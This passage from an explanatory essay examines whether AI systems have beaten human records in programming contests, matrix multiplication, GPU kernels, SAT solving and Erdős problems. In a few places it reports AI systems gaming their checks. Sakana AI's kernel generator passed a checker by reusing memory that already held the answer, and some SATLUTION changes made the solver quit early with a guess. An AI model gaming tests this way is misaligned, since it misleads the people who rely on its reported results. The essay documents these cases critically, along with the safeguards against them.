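but none in the first step, so a program that looks only at the next step would never buy the builder. ALE-Agent's program used a rule that Sakana AI calls "virtual power". It gave machines that were not yet running a value, as if they were already productive.

The program then improved its plan by simulated annealing, a standard technique from the 1980s. It makes a random change and keeps it if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change anyway with probability

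*e*<sup>−Δ/*T*</sup>,

where *T* is a number that the program lowers as it runs. A change that costs 10 points survives 37 percent of the time when *T* is 10 and less than 1 percent of the time when *T* is 2. Early on, the program can therefore pass through a worse plan on the way to a better one, which a search that keeps only improvements can't do.

Small changes would still rarely move the plan to a different overall strategy, such as investing in another series of machines. ALE-Agent's program therefore also rebuilt large parts of its plan at once. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, thinks this probably gave it the advantage. The setters had expected contestants to compare many rough strategies first and then refine the promising ones.

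ALE-Agent combined known techniques in a way that the setters had not expected for this problem. Sakana AI calls the result a "novel algorithm", which is too strong, because researchers have used the general method, large neighbourhood search, since the 1990s. The human runner-up, yosupo, also made large changes to escape from poor plans.

Hiroomi Nochide, who set the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models because a good greedy method seemed to require insight gained from experiments. The agent's win stunned him. But when he read its logs, he didn't find the insight he had in mind, and he thought people had still written better greedy methods. In his view, the agent won by trying a vast number of variations in promising directions, and found along the way a clever kind of annealing that he had not anticipated. If he is right, a system can beat every contestant even though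 it has less insight than the best of them.

ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro during the four-hour contest, at a total cost of about $1,300. It won, but Sakana AI calculates its overall rating as 2592, which would place it 66th among active users. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that it came 21st in a contest in May 2025. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) gives its earlier places as 8th to 53rd.

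At the World Tour Finals in July 2026, an OpenAI system won the heuristic division by a wide margin. The contest lasted two days, and the organisers had picked a problem they thought would favour people. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the final ranking uses inputs that played no part in the provisional ranking, so tuning a program to the earlier inputs doesn't help. Psyho said that OpenAI "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

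Taken literally, the ceiling claim is contradicted by these two wins, because in each case a system built on language models produced a better solution than any contestant had submitted. Someone who believes in the ceiling could fairly answer that they didn't mean records only a few hours or days old. Psyho's estimate that a dozen people could catch up within a week or so supports this answer, because it would mean that OpenAI's system reached a good solution much faster than people but didn't go beyond what they can do.

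### A web service and well-known techniques

ISUCON, a Japanese contest, is closer to ordinary professional work. Teams receive a slow web service and have eight hours to speed it up. A benchmark program simulates users, and a team's score depends on how many of the simulated users' actions the service completes correctly.

The service in 2026 was a photo-sharing network with servers in Asia, Europe and America. Messages between regions took an extra 100 milliseconds, and every region depended on one database in Asia. whywaita (2026), one of the setters, explains in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* that the best design the setters expected held the data in memory within each region, so that no server had to wait for a distant one. The organisers placed no limits on the use of AI. Of the 856 teams that registered, 662 completed at least one benchmark run.

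The winner, an engineer known as kawasy, let an agent built on Claude Code run uninterrupted for the full eight hours. According to laiso (2026), in *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい*, kawasy had spent more than three months preparing the agent, partly by testing it on problems from earlier contests. During the contest, the agent used what laiso calls fairly classical solutions. It removed the database and kept a copy of the data in every server's memory, with one server ordering all changes to keep the copies identical. It also calculated the security signatures for image links in advance, because they were slow to compute.

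Other contestants knew the basic design too. pirosiki (2026) writes in *ISUCON2026に参加して学生2位でした* that well-tuned ISUCON services usually end up reading everything from memory and using the database only for permanent storage. In the contest, pirosiki's team mostly kept reading from the database because some data had to be up to date in every region. It came 36th with 211,213 points. The runner-up, ichyo, also worked with AI agents, found a way to keep the copies of the data in sync, and scored 475,546 (ichyo, 2026, *ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記*). Reading from the database was probably one reason pirosiki's team scored lower.

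ichyo started by having one agent write a description of what the service did. A second agent designed the new version from this description and the contest manual, without seeing the original code, so that the deliberately inefficient design would not influence it. If the precaution was necessary, existing work can hold a model back simply by being in its prompt. Hiding the work is then an easy remedy.

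Later, ichyo's score got stuck at around 320,000. Until then, ichyo and the agents had concentrated on processor time and the speed of posting photos. ichyo decided to set aside all the earlier conclusions and start again from the logs. Many of the points turned out to come from simulated users who repeatedly logged in and out, and each login was waiting for messages between regions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed and wrote three changes in response to the logs, and the score rose to about 466,000.

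Many of the other teams also used agents, so this contest doesn't compare AI with people working alone. It suggests that a well-prepared agent doesn't need its owner's help during the eight hours, but kawasy's three months of preparation were also human help. Small differences in rank mean little, because the same code from ichyo scored between about 410,000 and 500,000, and only about 11,000 points separated second place from third.

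### Computing power, time and practice

Sceptics object that the systems use far more computing power than any contestant has. Nvidia's system ran on up to 760 high-end chips, and *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* says the comparison was not one of equal resources. whywaita worries that ISUCON could become a contest over who spends the most on coding agents.

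The objection is fair if the question is who programs more efficiently. It doesn't support the ceiling claim, which is that a model can't produce a better solution however much computation it uses. The objection matters most for intuition, because a high score after 1,800 programs per problem is weak evidence of good judgement.

Short time limits also help the systems. A person may spend an hour understanding a problem and another writing the first program, while an agent can write hundreds of programs in parallel. Iwata notes that ALE-Agent had done especially well in short contests, even when it used much the same methods as everyone else. Sakana AI says its agents still have to improve at tasks that last several days or more, but OpenAI's two-day win suggests that the advantage lasts longer than a few hours. According to Understanding AI, 2026 was probably the last year in which people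 had a realistic chance of winning such a contest. Even if that is right, we still don't know whether a system would beat the best solution that specialists reach after years of work.

Contest problems also resemble earlier ones. Nvidia researchers collected 22,000 problems, most of them from two decades of contests, and trained a smaller model on another model's solutions to them. Its score on the 2025 IOI problems with one attempt rose from 130 to 280 points. ISUCON's setters left out a database fault that had appeared in almost every earlier contest, partly because agents had learned so much about ISUCON that they would fix it at once. Many people who practised on old ISUCON problems reported that agents soon beat the original winning scores. Those scores are a kind of human record, but the agents could have learned from what contestants later wrote about the problems.

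Human contestants train on past problems too, so the resemblance doesn't make the contests unfair, but it does limit what we can conclude from a win. Setters choose problems that a very good programmer can solve in a few hours, usually by combining or adapting known techniques. A system could therefore win every contest of this kind without inventing a method. Minaiev said that D and E were harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen, which makes it less likely that the system was recalling a close match, but a hard problem can still have a solution made of familiar steps.

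How far the results can be trusted depends on who scored them. AtCoder ran and scored its own finals, although OpenAI sponsored both, and the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards in 2026. ALE-Agent competed in an AtCoder contest with public standings, so its first place is well established, but the account of its discoveries comes mainly from Sakana AI. Nvidia's entry was unofficial, and no one from the IOI supervised it. The researchers later ran the standard version of their system five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.7 points, and its lowest score, 495.0, would have put it just behind the best student. The live result was therefore not a fluke, but the lead was small enough that an unlucky run could have lost it. Nvidia plans to release the model, which would let others repeat the test, though the problems would no longer be new.

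Companies are also more likely to publicise a win than a 30th-place finish. An agent with a 5 percent chance of winning each contest has about a 40 percent chance of winning at least one of ten. Sakana AI published ALE-Agent's weaker results alongside its victory, so readers can see that the win was well above its usual level.

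## Records on programming problems with no known best answer

A contest record may be only a few hours old when a system beats it. For some other programming problems, specialists have spent decades improving the best known solution without knowing whether a better one was possible. If a system built on a language model improves on one of these solutions, the ceiling claim is false for that problem. Each time, researchers need to check whether the old record was the best known solution and whether the new one works.

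### Multiplying 4 by 4 matrices

Suppose the first of two 2 by 2 matrices has the rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), and the second has the rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*). The top left entry of their product is *ae* + *bg*. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the usual method needs eight. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. It multiplies sums of entries, such as (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*), then adds and subtracts the seven results to get all four entries.

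Saving one multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. To multiply two 4 by 4 matrices, a program can cut each into four 2 by 2 blocks, apply Strassen's method to the blocks, and apply it again to each of the seven block products. This takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the usual method. Strassen's method needs more additions, but Google DeepMind (2022) points out that multiplications matter much more for overall efficiency. Adding two large blocks takes far less work than multiplying them.

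Strassen's 49 stood for 56 years. In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had found a method with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. For 16 by 16 matrices, a program that uses the method at two levels needs 48 × 48 = 2,304 multiplications instead of 2,401. For matrices with about a million rows, it can use the method at ten levels, which saves

1 − (48/49)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 19 percent.

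Anyone can check the result by expanding the 48 products and combining them as the method prescribes. This gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, of which 64 should be 1 and the rest 0. The method uses only whole numbers and halves, so the check involves no rounding.

It takes more care to say what the old record was. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd had published a method that also multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. It uses the identity

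*x*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub> = (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub>)(*x*<sub>2</sub> + *y*<sub>1</sub>) − *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> − *y*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub>.

The product *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> involves only a row of the first matrix, so a program can calculate it once and reuse it for every entry in that row. The same is true of *y*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub> and the columns of the second matrix. The total is 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications, and a refinement from 1970 needs only 46. But the identity holds only if the order of multiplication makes no difference, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so Winograd's method can't multiply blocks. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed but don't work recursively.

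AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system that was not a language model, had found a method with 47 multiplications that works on blocks, but only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's record is therefore for methods that work both on blocks and in ordinary arithmetic.

The use of complex numbers was a drawback because multiplying two of them takes at least three ordinary multiplications. Strassen's method is therefore better for matrices of ordinary numbers until (49/48)<sup>*k*</sup> is more than 3, where *k* is the number of levels. This takes 54 levels, and no computer could store a matrix that large. A month later, Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the drawback by transforming AlphaEvolve's method into one that uses only fractions. Their version works in any arithmetic except where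 1 + 1 = 0. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (March 2026) improved the method's accuracy but still used 48 multiplications.

AlphaEvolve also improved the records for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes. For example, multiplying a 3 by 4 matrix by a 4 by 7 matrix now takes 63 multiplications instead of 66. It only matched the best known methods for two 3 by 3 matrices (23 multiplications) and two 5 by 5 matrices (93 multiplications). Novikov and colleagues sometimes got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program, though the 4 by 4 result came from a simple starting program.

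### A lower exponent for very large matrices

Theorists compare methods by how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger. If multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>ω</sup> operations, ω is the method's exponent. The usual method has an exponent of 3, Strassen's has log<sub>2</sub>7 ≈ 2.807, and AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications give log<sub>4</sub>48 ≈ 2.792. AlphaEvolve's exponent was never close to a record, because people had reached 2.371339 by 2025. Methods with exponents that low have little practical use, since their overheads are too large for any realistic matrix.

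Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered the exponent to about 2.3755 in 1990, and later researchers lowered it by only about 0.004 more over the next 35 years. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues reported 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They reformulated the existing method's central optimization problem so that they could solve larger versions of it, designed a new procedure for solving it, and then used AlphaEvolve to refine that procedure. The team included Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who had helped set the previous record, so specialists were using a language model to improve their own method slightly.

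OpenAI then published two much larger improvements, which it credits to an unnamed internal model. A preprint dated September 24 gave an exponent below 2.258 for complex numbers, and another dated October 2 gave 9/4, or 2.25. The total drop from the August record is nearly 30 times the drop over the previous 36 years. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the older method's exponent to 2.37115924, but OpenAI's was already lower.

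Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam write in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) that OpenAI's proof uses new ideas. It approaches matrices through polynomials, such as 2 + 3*z*. Multiplying two polynomials with *a* and *b* coefficients takes only *a* + *b* − 1 multiplications instead of *ab*. The proof shows how to fit three smaller polynomial products into a single larger one.

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned this trick into an explicit algorithm, and a small example shows how his version works. Suppose *A* and *P*<sub>1</sub> to *P*<sub>4</sub> are polynomials with two coefficients each, and a program has to multiply *A* by each of the other four. Three multiplications are enough:

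*A*(*P*<sub>1</sub> − *zP*<sub>2</sub>), *A*(*P*<sub>2</sub> − *zP*<sub>3</sub>) and *A*(*P*<sub>3</sub> − *zP*<sub>4</sub>).

The program adds the first result, *z* times the second, and *z*<sup>2</sup> times the third. The *AP*<sub>2</sub> and *AP*<sub>3</sub> terms cancel, leaving *AP*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sup>3</sup>*AP*<sub>4</sub>. Since *AP*<sub>1</sub> has no power of *z* above *z*<sup>2</sup> and *z*<sup>3</sup>*AP*<sub>4</sub> has none below *z*<sup>3</sup>, the program can read off *AP*<sub>1</sub> and *AP*<sub>4</sub> separately. It then gets *AP*<sub>2</sub> and *AP*<sub>3</sub> by subtraction.

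So far this saves nothing overall, because each polynomial multiplied by *A* now has three coefficients instead of two. But with six products and five multiplications, the sum becomes *AP*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sup>5</sup>*AP*<sub>6</sub>, which has no terms in *z*<sup>3</sup> or *z*<sup>4</sup>. Pass fits part of a seventh product into those two powers without making the inputs longer, and the gain comes from this extra product.

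He then repeats the step many times in many variables, which eventually gives a method for multiplying blocks, like Strassen's but far larger. If each step uses *c* multiplications, the exponent can get as close as anyone likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*).

With *c* = 10, the exponent is about 2.367, already below the August record. As *c* grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

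This record has unusually strong support. Software has checked OpenAI's proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Amanov and colleagues published their own version of the argument within a month, as did Pass, and Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) published another in November, in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. The Amanov and Doğan papers also extend the argument from complex numbers to every number system that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of how much of the work the model did alone, but that doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

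The result has no practical use yet. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", meaning that its hidden overhead is so large that it wouldn't save time on any matrix that exists. But the ceiling claim is about the best recorded solution, and this one is far better than anything people had found, by the measure theorists have used since Strassen.

Amanov and colleagues prove that the same ingredients can't take the exponent below 9/4. In a preprint of November 24, OpenAI claimed that no method can. If that is right, the record can't be beaten. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI has formalized the claim about the exponent in Lean, but a search on November 26 found no published assessment by outside mathematicians. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had claimed in September that the best possible exponent is 2, so at least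 one of the two claims is wrong.

Kasanmascheff also describes a claimed record for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard fast method takes about *N* log *N* steps for *N* samples. OpenAI's paper gives a method whose step count gets arbitrarily close to *N*√(log *N*), at least in an idealised circuit. For a million samples, log<sub>2</sub>*N* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, but constant factors could easily cancel this reduction. OpenAI has also formalised this result in Lean. If outside experts confirm the result, it will be another large improvement on an algorithm that people have studied intensively since the 1960s.

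### Faster programs on real machines

Records for running time are more useful, but it's harder to establish what the best human program was. A machine at Google can run out of memory while its processors are still partly idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule that assigns jobs by comparing what each job needs with what each machine has free. By Google's own figures, the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide.

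Google also says AlphaEvolve made a kernel used to train its Gemini models 23 percent faster by finding a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. This cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. It also made a kernel for a calculation called attention up to 32.5 percent faster. Outsiders can't check these figures, and the speedups are measured against the code Google was using at the time, which may not have been the best anyone could write. The savings could still be very valuable because, as Novikov and colleagues note, these programs run repeatedly.

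A public competition gives a better comparison. GPU Mode, an online community of people who write programs for graphics chips, ran one for kernels that perform TriMul, an operation in DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) worked on the same problem after the competition, in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. Their system, TTT-Discover, further trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on this one problem. The run took 50 rounds of 512 attempts each and cost about $500.

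Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise a model's average score, which is the wrong aim when a single excellent program is enough. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead maximised

log E[*e*<sup>β*R*</sup>],

where *R* is an attempt's score, E means the average over attempts, and a larger β gives more weight to the best ones. Suppose one version of the model scores 5 on both of two attempts, and another scores 0 and 9. The first has the higher average, 5 compared with 4.5. With β = 1, though, the formula gives 5 for the first and about 8.3 for the second, so training favours the version that produced the 9.

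The table gives the running times of the best TriMul kernels in microseconds. The last column is for the same model with the same number of attempts but no extra training.

| Chip | Best human entry | TTT-Discover | Best of 25,600 attempts without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,531 | 2,198 | 9,220 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,371 | 1,161 | 5,390 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,039 | 914 | 3,255 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,516 | 1,556 | 4,902 |

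TTT-Discover's kernel was the fastest on all four chips, although the system had timed its attempts only on the H100. The A100 and H100 results come from the official leaderboard. A server problem prevented official entries for the other two chips, so the team ran the organisers' test software itself, and the organisers verified the setup. At least for this problem, learning from the results of earlier attempts achieved much more than repeated guessing. Without that extra training, the best of 25,600 attempts on the H100 was slower than the fifth-best human entry.

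GPU Mode's organisers reviewed the code and found that it resembled the best human solutions but was "executed on better". The program spent most of its time moving data in and out of memory, so the system reduced this by merging several small operations into one. Most human entrants had failed to merge some of the more complex operations. The program calls an existing human-written library for the main matrix multiplication. It also stores some values with less precision, which the rules allowed but which the organisers said could cause errors in full-scale use.

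The same method didn't beat the record in GPU Mode's competition for a kernel used by DeepSeek's models. On three machines, its kernels were slightly slower than the top human entry, though the differences were within the margin of error. The kernels mostly relied on one setting of a standard tool that speeds up code automatically. On a past AtCoder heuristic contest, TTT-Discover's program scored 567,062 points, compared with 566,997 for the best human program, a lead of about 0.01 percent.

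*Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports similar tests on computer systems, the software that moves data and divides work between machines. The tests used evolutionary search on several problems. In the best cases, the evolved programs ran five times as fast as the best earlier design or cut costs by half.

The fivefold speed-up was on the problem of spreading the parts of a large AI model over many chips so that no chip has too much work. A well-known method sorts the parts by workload and deals them out like playing cards, reversing direction after each round. With four chips and workloads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first chip gets 8 and 1, the second 7 and 2, the third 6 and 3, and the last 5 and 4, so each has a total of 9. The evolved program used this pattern but handled all the parts at once instead of going through them in a loop. This let it decide where to put the parts much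 faster than the earlier program, though it didn't balance the work any better.

### Solvers for logical formulas

The Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether a logical formula can be true. For example, "(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *z*) and (not *y* or not *z*)" is true if *x* and *z* are true and *y* is false. Real formulas can have millions of variables, and engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software. Researchers have held a competition for these programs since 2002, so the record is public and a large community has worked on the problem over that time.

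*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system for improving whole solvers, which contain tens of thousands of lines of code. It started with five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned changes and another wrote them. A cluster of 800 processors then tested the new solver on that competition's 400 formulas in about an hour.

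After 70 cycles, the team ran the evolved solvers on the formulas from the 2025 competition, which had not been used in the process. The three best solved 347, 345 and 344 of them. The competition's winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331.

Yu, Liang and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, on faster machines than the official ones. On the official machines, the winner solved 327 formulas and the runner-up 321. The difference in speed shouldn't matter much, because they ran all the solvers on the same machines and the top three official entries finished in the same order. But if they chose the three evolved solvers because of their results on the 2025 formulas, the lead would look slightly larger than it should. An official entry tested on unseen formulas would be stronger evidence.

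The winner may not have been entirely human work either. The paper calls it human-designed in the abstract but later calls it "the evolved solver". SATLUTION's lead over the runner-up is even larger, so its result doesn't depend on how the winner was made.

The solver's answers are easy to check. To show that a formula can be true, the solver has to supply values for the variables, which a program can put into the formula. To show that it can't be true, the solver has to supply a proof, which a separate program checks. These checks were essential because, in trials without a set of rules written by the team, some changes made the solver stop early and return a guess that the formula could be true. In one such early trial, 7 of 20 cycles failed and another 8 made the solver much worse.

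The choice of score also affected which formulas the solvers got better at. When Yu, Liang and colleagues rewarded the number of formulas solved, the system mainly improved at proving that formulas can't be true. After 33 cycles, they added the competition's score, the average running time with a heavy penalty for each unsolved formula. The system then worked mainly on finding solutions faster. They had left this score out until then because they worried that the system would learn to exploit it.

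Most of the changes applied known techniques in new places. Two of the original solvers already used a bandit method, which tries several strategies and gradually favours those that work best. SATLUTION extended this method to other parts of the solver. It also added a way of updating estimates that is used in training neural networks, and a technique for exploiting symmetry that came from another of the original solvers. The code grew by more than 10,000 lines, and the changes depend on each other so much that the team couldn't measure which ones mattered. The improvement may come from one very good idea or, more likely, from many small ones.

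### Speed-ups that were shallow or false

Other evidence suggests that models usually find small improvements instead of new algorithms. *AlgoTune* (2025), by Ori Press and colleagues, asked models to speed up more than 150 programs for calculations such as solving equations and compressing data. The starting programs came mostly from popular scientific libraries. The best model made them 1.72 times as fast on average. The researchers found that it had made mostly surface-level changes, such as calling a more suitable library function or compiling slow code, and had found no new algorithms.

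The finding in *AlgoTune* is consistent with the records. The models had a budget of about $1 per problem, compared with around $500 for a TTT-Discover run or 70 hours on a large cluster for SATLUTION. On such a small budget, it makes sense to start with easy changes, which often work because library programs have to handle every kind of input. *AlgoTune* also compared the models' programs with widely used ones, not the fastest known, so even a very large speed-up wouldn't have shown that a model had beaten the best human program. Its results suggest that models do competent engineering when they work quickly on ordinary programming problems.

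A reported speed-up can also be false. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that wrote kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as common ones. Outside programmers soon ran some of them and got very different results, and one was slower than the original. Like the agent in Luu's account, the system had found a way to score well without doing the work. The checker reused memory that still contained the right answer, so a kernel could pass without calculating it. Sakana AI acknowledged the flaw and withdrew the claim.

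Some records are much less exposed to this problem than others. Anyone can check the method that uses 48 multiplications by expanding the products by hand, so a flawed timer can't make it look correct if it's wrong. A Lean proof is also hard to fake, provided it proves the right statement. Running times are more exposed because they depend on the test program, the inputs and the machine. Among these, the TriMul result is more convincing than Google's internal figures because the competition's organisers had already tested their checker on many human entries.

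### What was new in each solution

A system can beat a record by finding better numbers for a known method, using a known method in a new place, or finding a new algorithm.

| Problem | Earlier record | New record | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix exponent, August 2026 | 2.371339 | 2.371177 | Better numbers in a known method |
| TriMul kernel on the H100 | 1,371 microseconds | 1,161 microseconds | Known techniques, more thoroughly applied |
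| SAT formulas from 2025 | 334 solved | 347 solved | Known techniques in new places |
| 4 by 4 matrices | 49 multiplications | 48 multiplications | A new algorithm, found by numerical search |
| Matrix exponent, October 2026 | 2.371177 | 2.25 | A new algorithm based on a new approach |

Every row of this table contradicts the claim that models trained on human work can't produce better solutions than humans have, because that claim concerns a solution's quality, not its originality. The last two rows are the most relevant to whether models can have new ideas.

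The 4 by 4 method is hard to classify as either a discovery or a well-tuned set of constants because, as with the charge of recombination, the answer depends on what counts as a part. The method computes 48 products, each of a weighted sum of the 16 entries of one matrix and a weighted sum of the 16 entries of the other, then adds each product to the 16 entries of the result with further weights. Each product therefore has 48 weights, and the whole method is a list of 48 × 48 = 2,304 numbers. Strassen's method is likewise a list of 7 × 12 = 84 numbers, and mathematicians consider it a great discovery.

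But although the solution was new, the thinking that led to it seems to have been fairly ordinary. The 2,304 numbers came from the search program that AlphaEvolve had improved, and many of the improvements were standard machine learning techniques. One replaced the search's optimizer with a common variant, and another occasionally overwrote some of the values at random so that the search wouldn't get stuck. It is also harder to get an insight from the resulting numbers than from Winograd's identity.

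OpenAI's proof is better evidence of a new idea. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the mathematics that OpenAI released in October, reports that one central step of the proof combines three old tools: a way of using Fourier transforms from earlier work on matrix multiplication, Strassen's theory of approximate methods, and a counting technique from information theory. The study describes the resulting argument as new for this problem. Human researchers knew these tools and had been trying to lower the exponent for decades. If this is recombination, then recombining old ideas can produce an advance that specialists in the field had missed.

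People still did much of the work in several of these cases. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out what to ask for and how to score the results, because hidden requirements often became clear only when the system produced something useless. Yu, Liang and colleagues wrote SATLUTION's evaluator and its first rules by hand. By contrast, Yuksekgonul and colleagues say they never intervened while their system worked on its mathematical problems. *Barbarians at the Gate* predicts that researchers will increasingly concentrate on choosing problems, suggesting starting points and learning from the solutions.

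Recognising which results matter may also remain a human task for a while. OpenAI's November preprint on the matrix exponent apparently contains, as an intermediate step, a result about checking lists for duplicates that researchers had sought since the early 1970s. Nothing in the paper presents the result as important. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, OpenAI did not announce it, and the outside researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it while reading the paper. Specialists had not yet confirmed the result by early December.

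## Tests that would separate a new solution from a retrieved one

A checker can confirm that a solution is correct, but not where it came from. A system might set a record with a method from a forgotten paper in its training text. A person would then have beaten the official record first, so the system's result wouldn't refute the claim that models can't do better than the humans they learned from.

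### Erdős problems that people had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. In 2023 another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, began collecting them on a website. He listed a problem as open when he didn't know of a solution, but sometimes one existed. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and that mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier.

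eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes what happened in October 2025, when people at OpenAI tried GPT-5 on the list. Mark Sellke, a mathematician there, wrote that it had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, a vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had been open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Weil deleted his post, but as The Decoder notes, other OpenAI researchers had already repeated the claim.

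Finding those papers was useful, and AI tools later helped settle many more Erdős problems in the same way. But this was retrieval, so it doesn't show whether a model can exceed past work. The mistake was unusually easy to catch because GPT-5 had given references. If it had written out one of the old proofs in its own words, Bloom would have had to recognise an argument from a paper he had never seen.

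### Cases that experts accepted as new

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, and the model showed that it can grow faster than that.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom name this result and two others as AI solutions to famous problems that mathematicians had written numerous papers about. Bloom calls the three solutions a watershed. He is much less impressed by many of AI's other solutions to Erdős problems, where the problems were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

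A complete solution to a famous problem is unlikely to go unnoticed, because many specialists are working on it. A forgotten paper is a much more plausible source for a model's solution when hardly anyone has looked at the problem.

A model may have taken the main idea from recent work even when the problem is well known. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from a model called Astra. OpenAI said at first that nobody had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, mathematicians soon traced two of the most exciting results to recent papers that OpenAI had not properly credited.

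One result concerned how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with 1,000 or more dimensions. Its proof depended on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. The other result answered an old question about whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a particular way. A group is a set whose members combine according to certain rules, and Astra found a group that simpler ones can't approximate this way. The key step joined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-authored the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

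Neither paper contained the answer about groups, so Astra did not retrieve it. It combined published ideas into a result nobody had recorded. That contradicts the claim that models cannot go beyond existing human results, but not the claim that they only recombine existing ideas. A search for prior art therefore has to cover each main idea in a solution as well as the whole solution.

### 68 open problems and a fixed budget

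The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in a 2026 lecture that companies announce their successes but not their failures. They also often leave out the cost, the amount of human help and how much of the answer was already published. FrontierMath Erdős, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids most of these problems.

Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his website that were open in August 2026. Each had to be important enough that a person could publish a solution in a leading journal. Since no solution was known at that date, a model whose training data ended before then can't have memorised one.

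To succeed, a model has to write a proof or disproof of the conjecture in Lean. The model works on one isolated computer and a program called Comparator checks the proof on another, so the model can't alter the checker. Comparator also rejects a proof that changes a definition to make the conjecture trivial, or that assumes the result. Neither computer has internet access, but the model can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

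Five models each had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four settled none. Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because it had cost $405. Astra's whole run cost about $20,000, or around $10,000 per counted success.

Epoch AI then ran Astra again with bigger budgets, but these attempts don't count towards the score because they followed no fixed plan (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Across all attempts, Astra settled five conjectures for a total of more than $220,000. A company that announced only the five proofs and the price of each would have given a very different impression.

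One of the five is from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. For example, {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. For a set of *n* numbers, doubling from 1 gives a largest member of 2<sup>*n*</sup>/2, and the best human method had reduced this to about 0.22 × 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Erdős conjectured that the largest member can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction if the set is large enough. This is a measurable record, as a program's running time is, and nobody had come close to it.

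Astra disproved another conjecture six times, and Adamczewski and Bloom think, after a quick look, that it used three different arguments. This is some evidence that it wasn't reproducing a single forgotten paper, since it would then probably have given the same argument each time.

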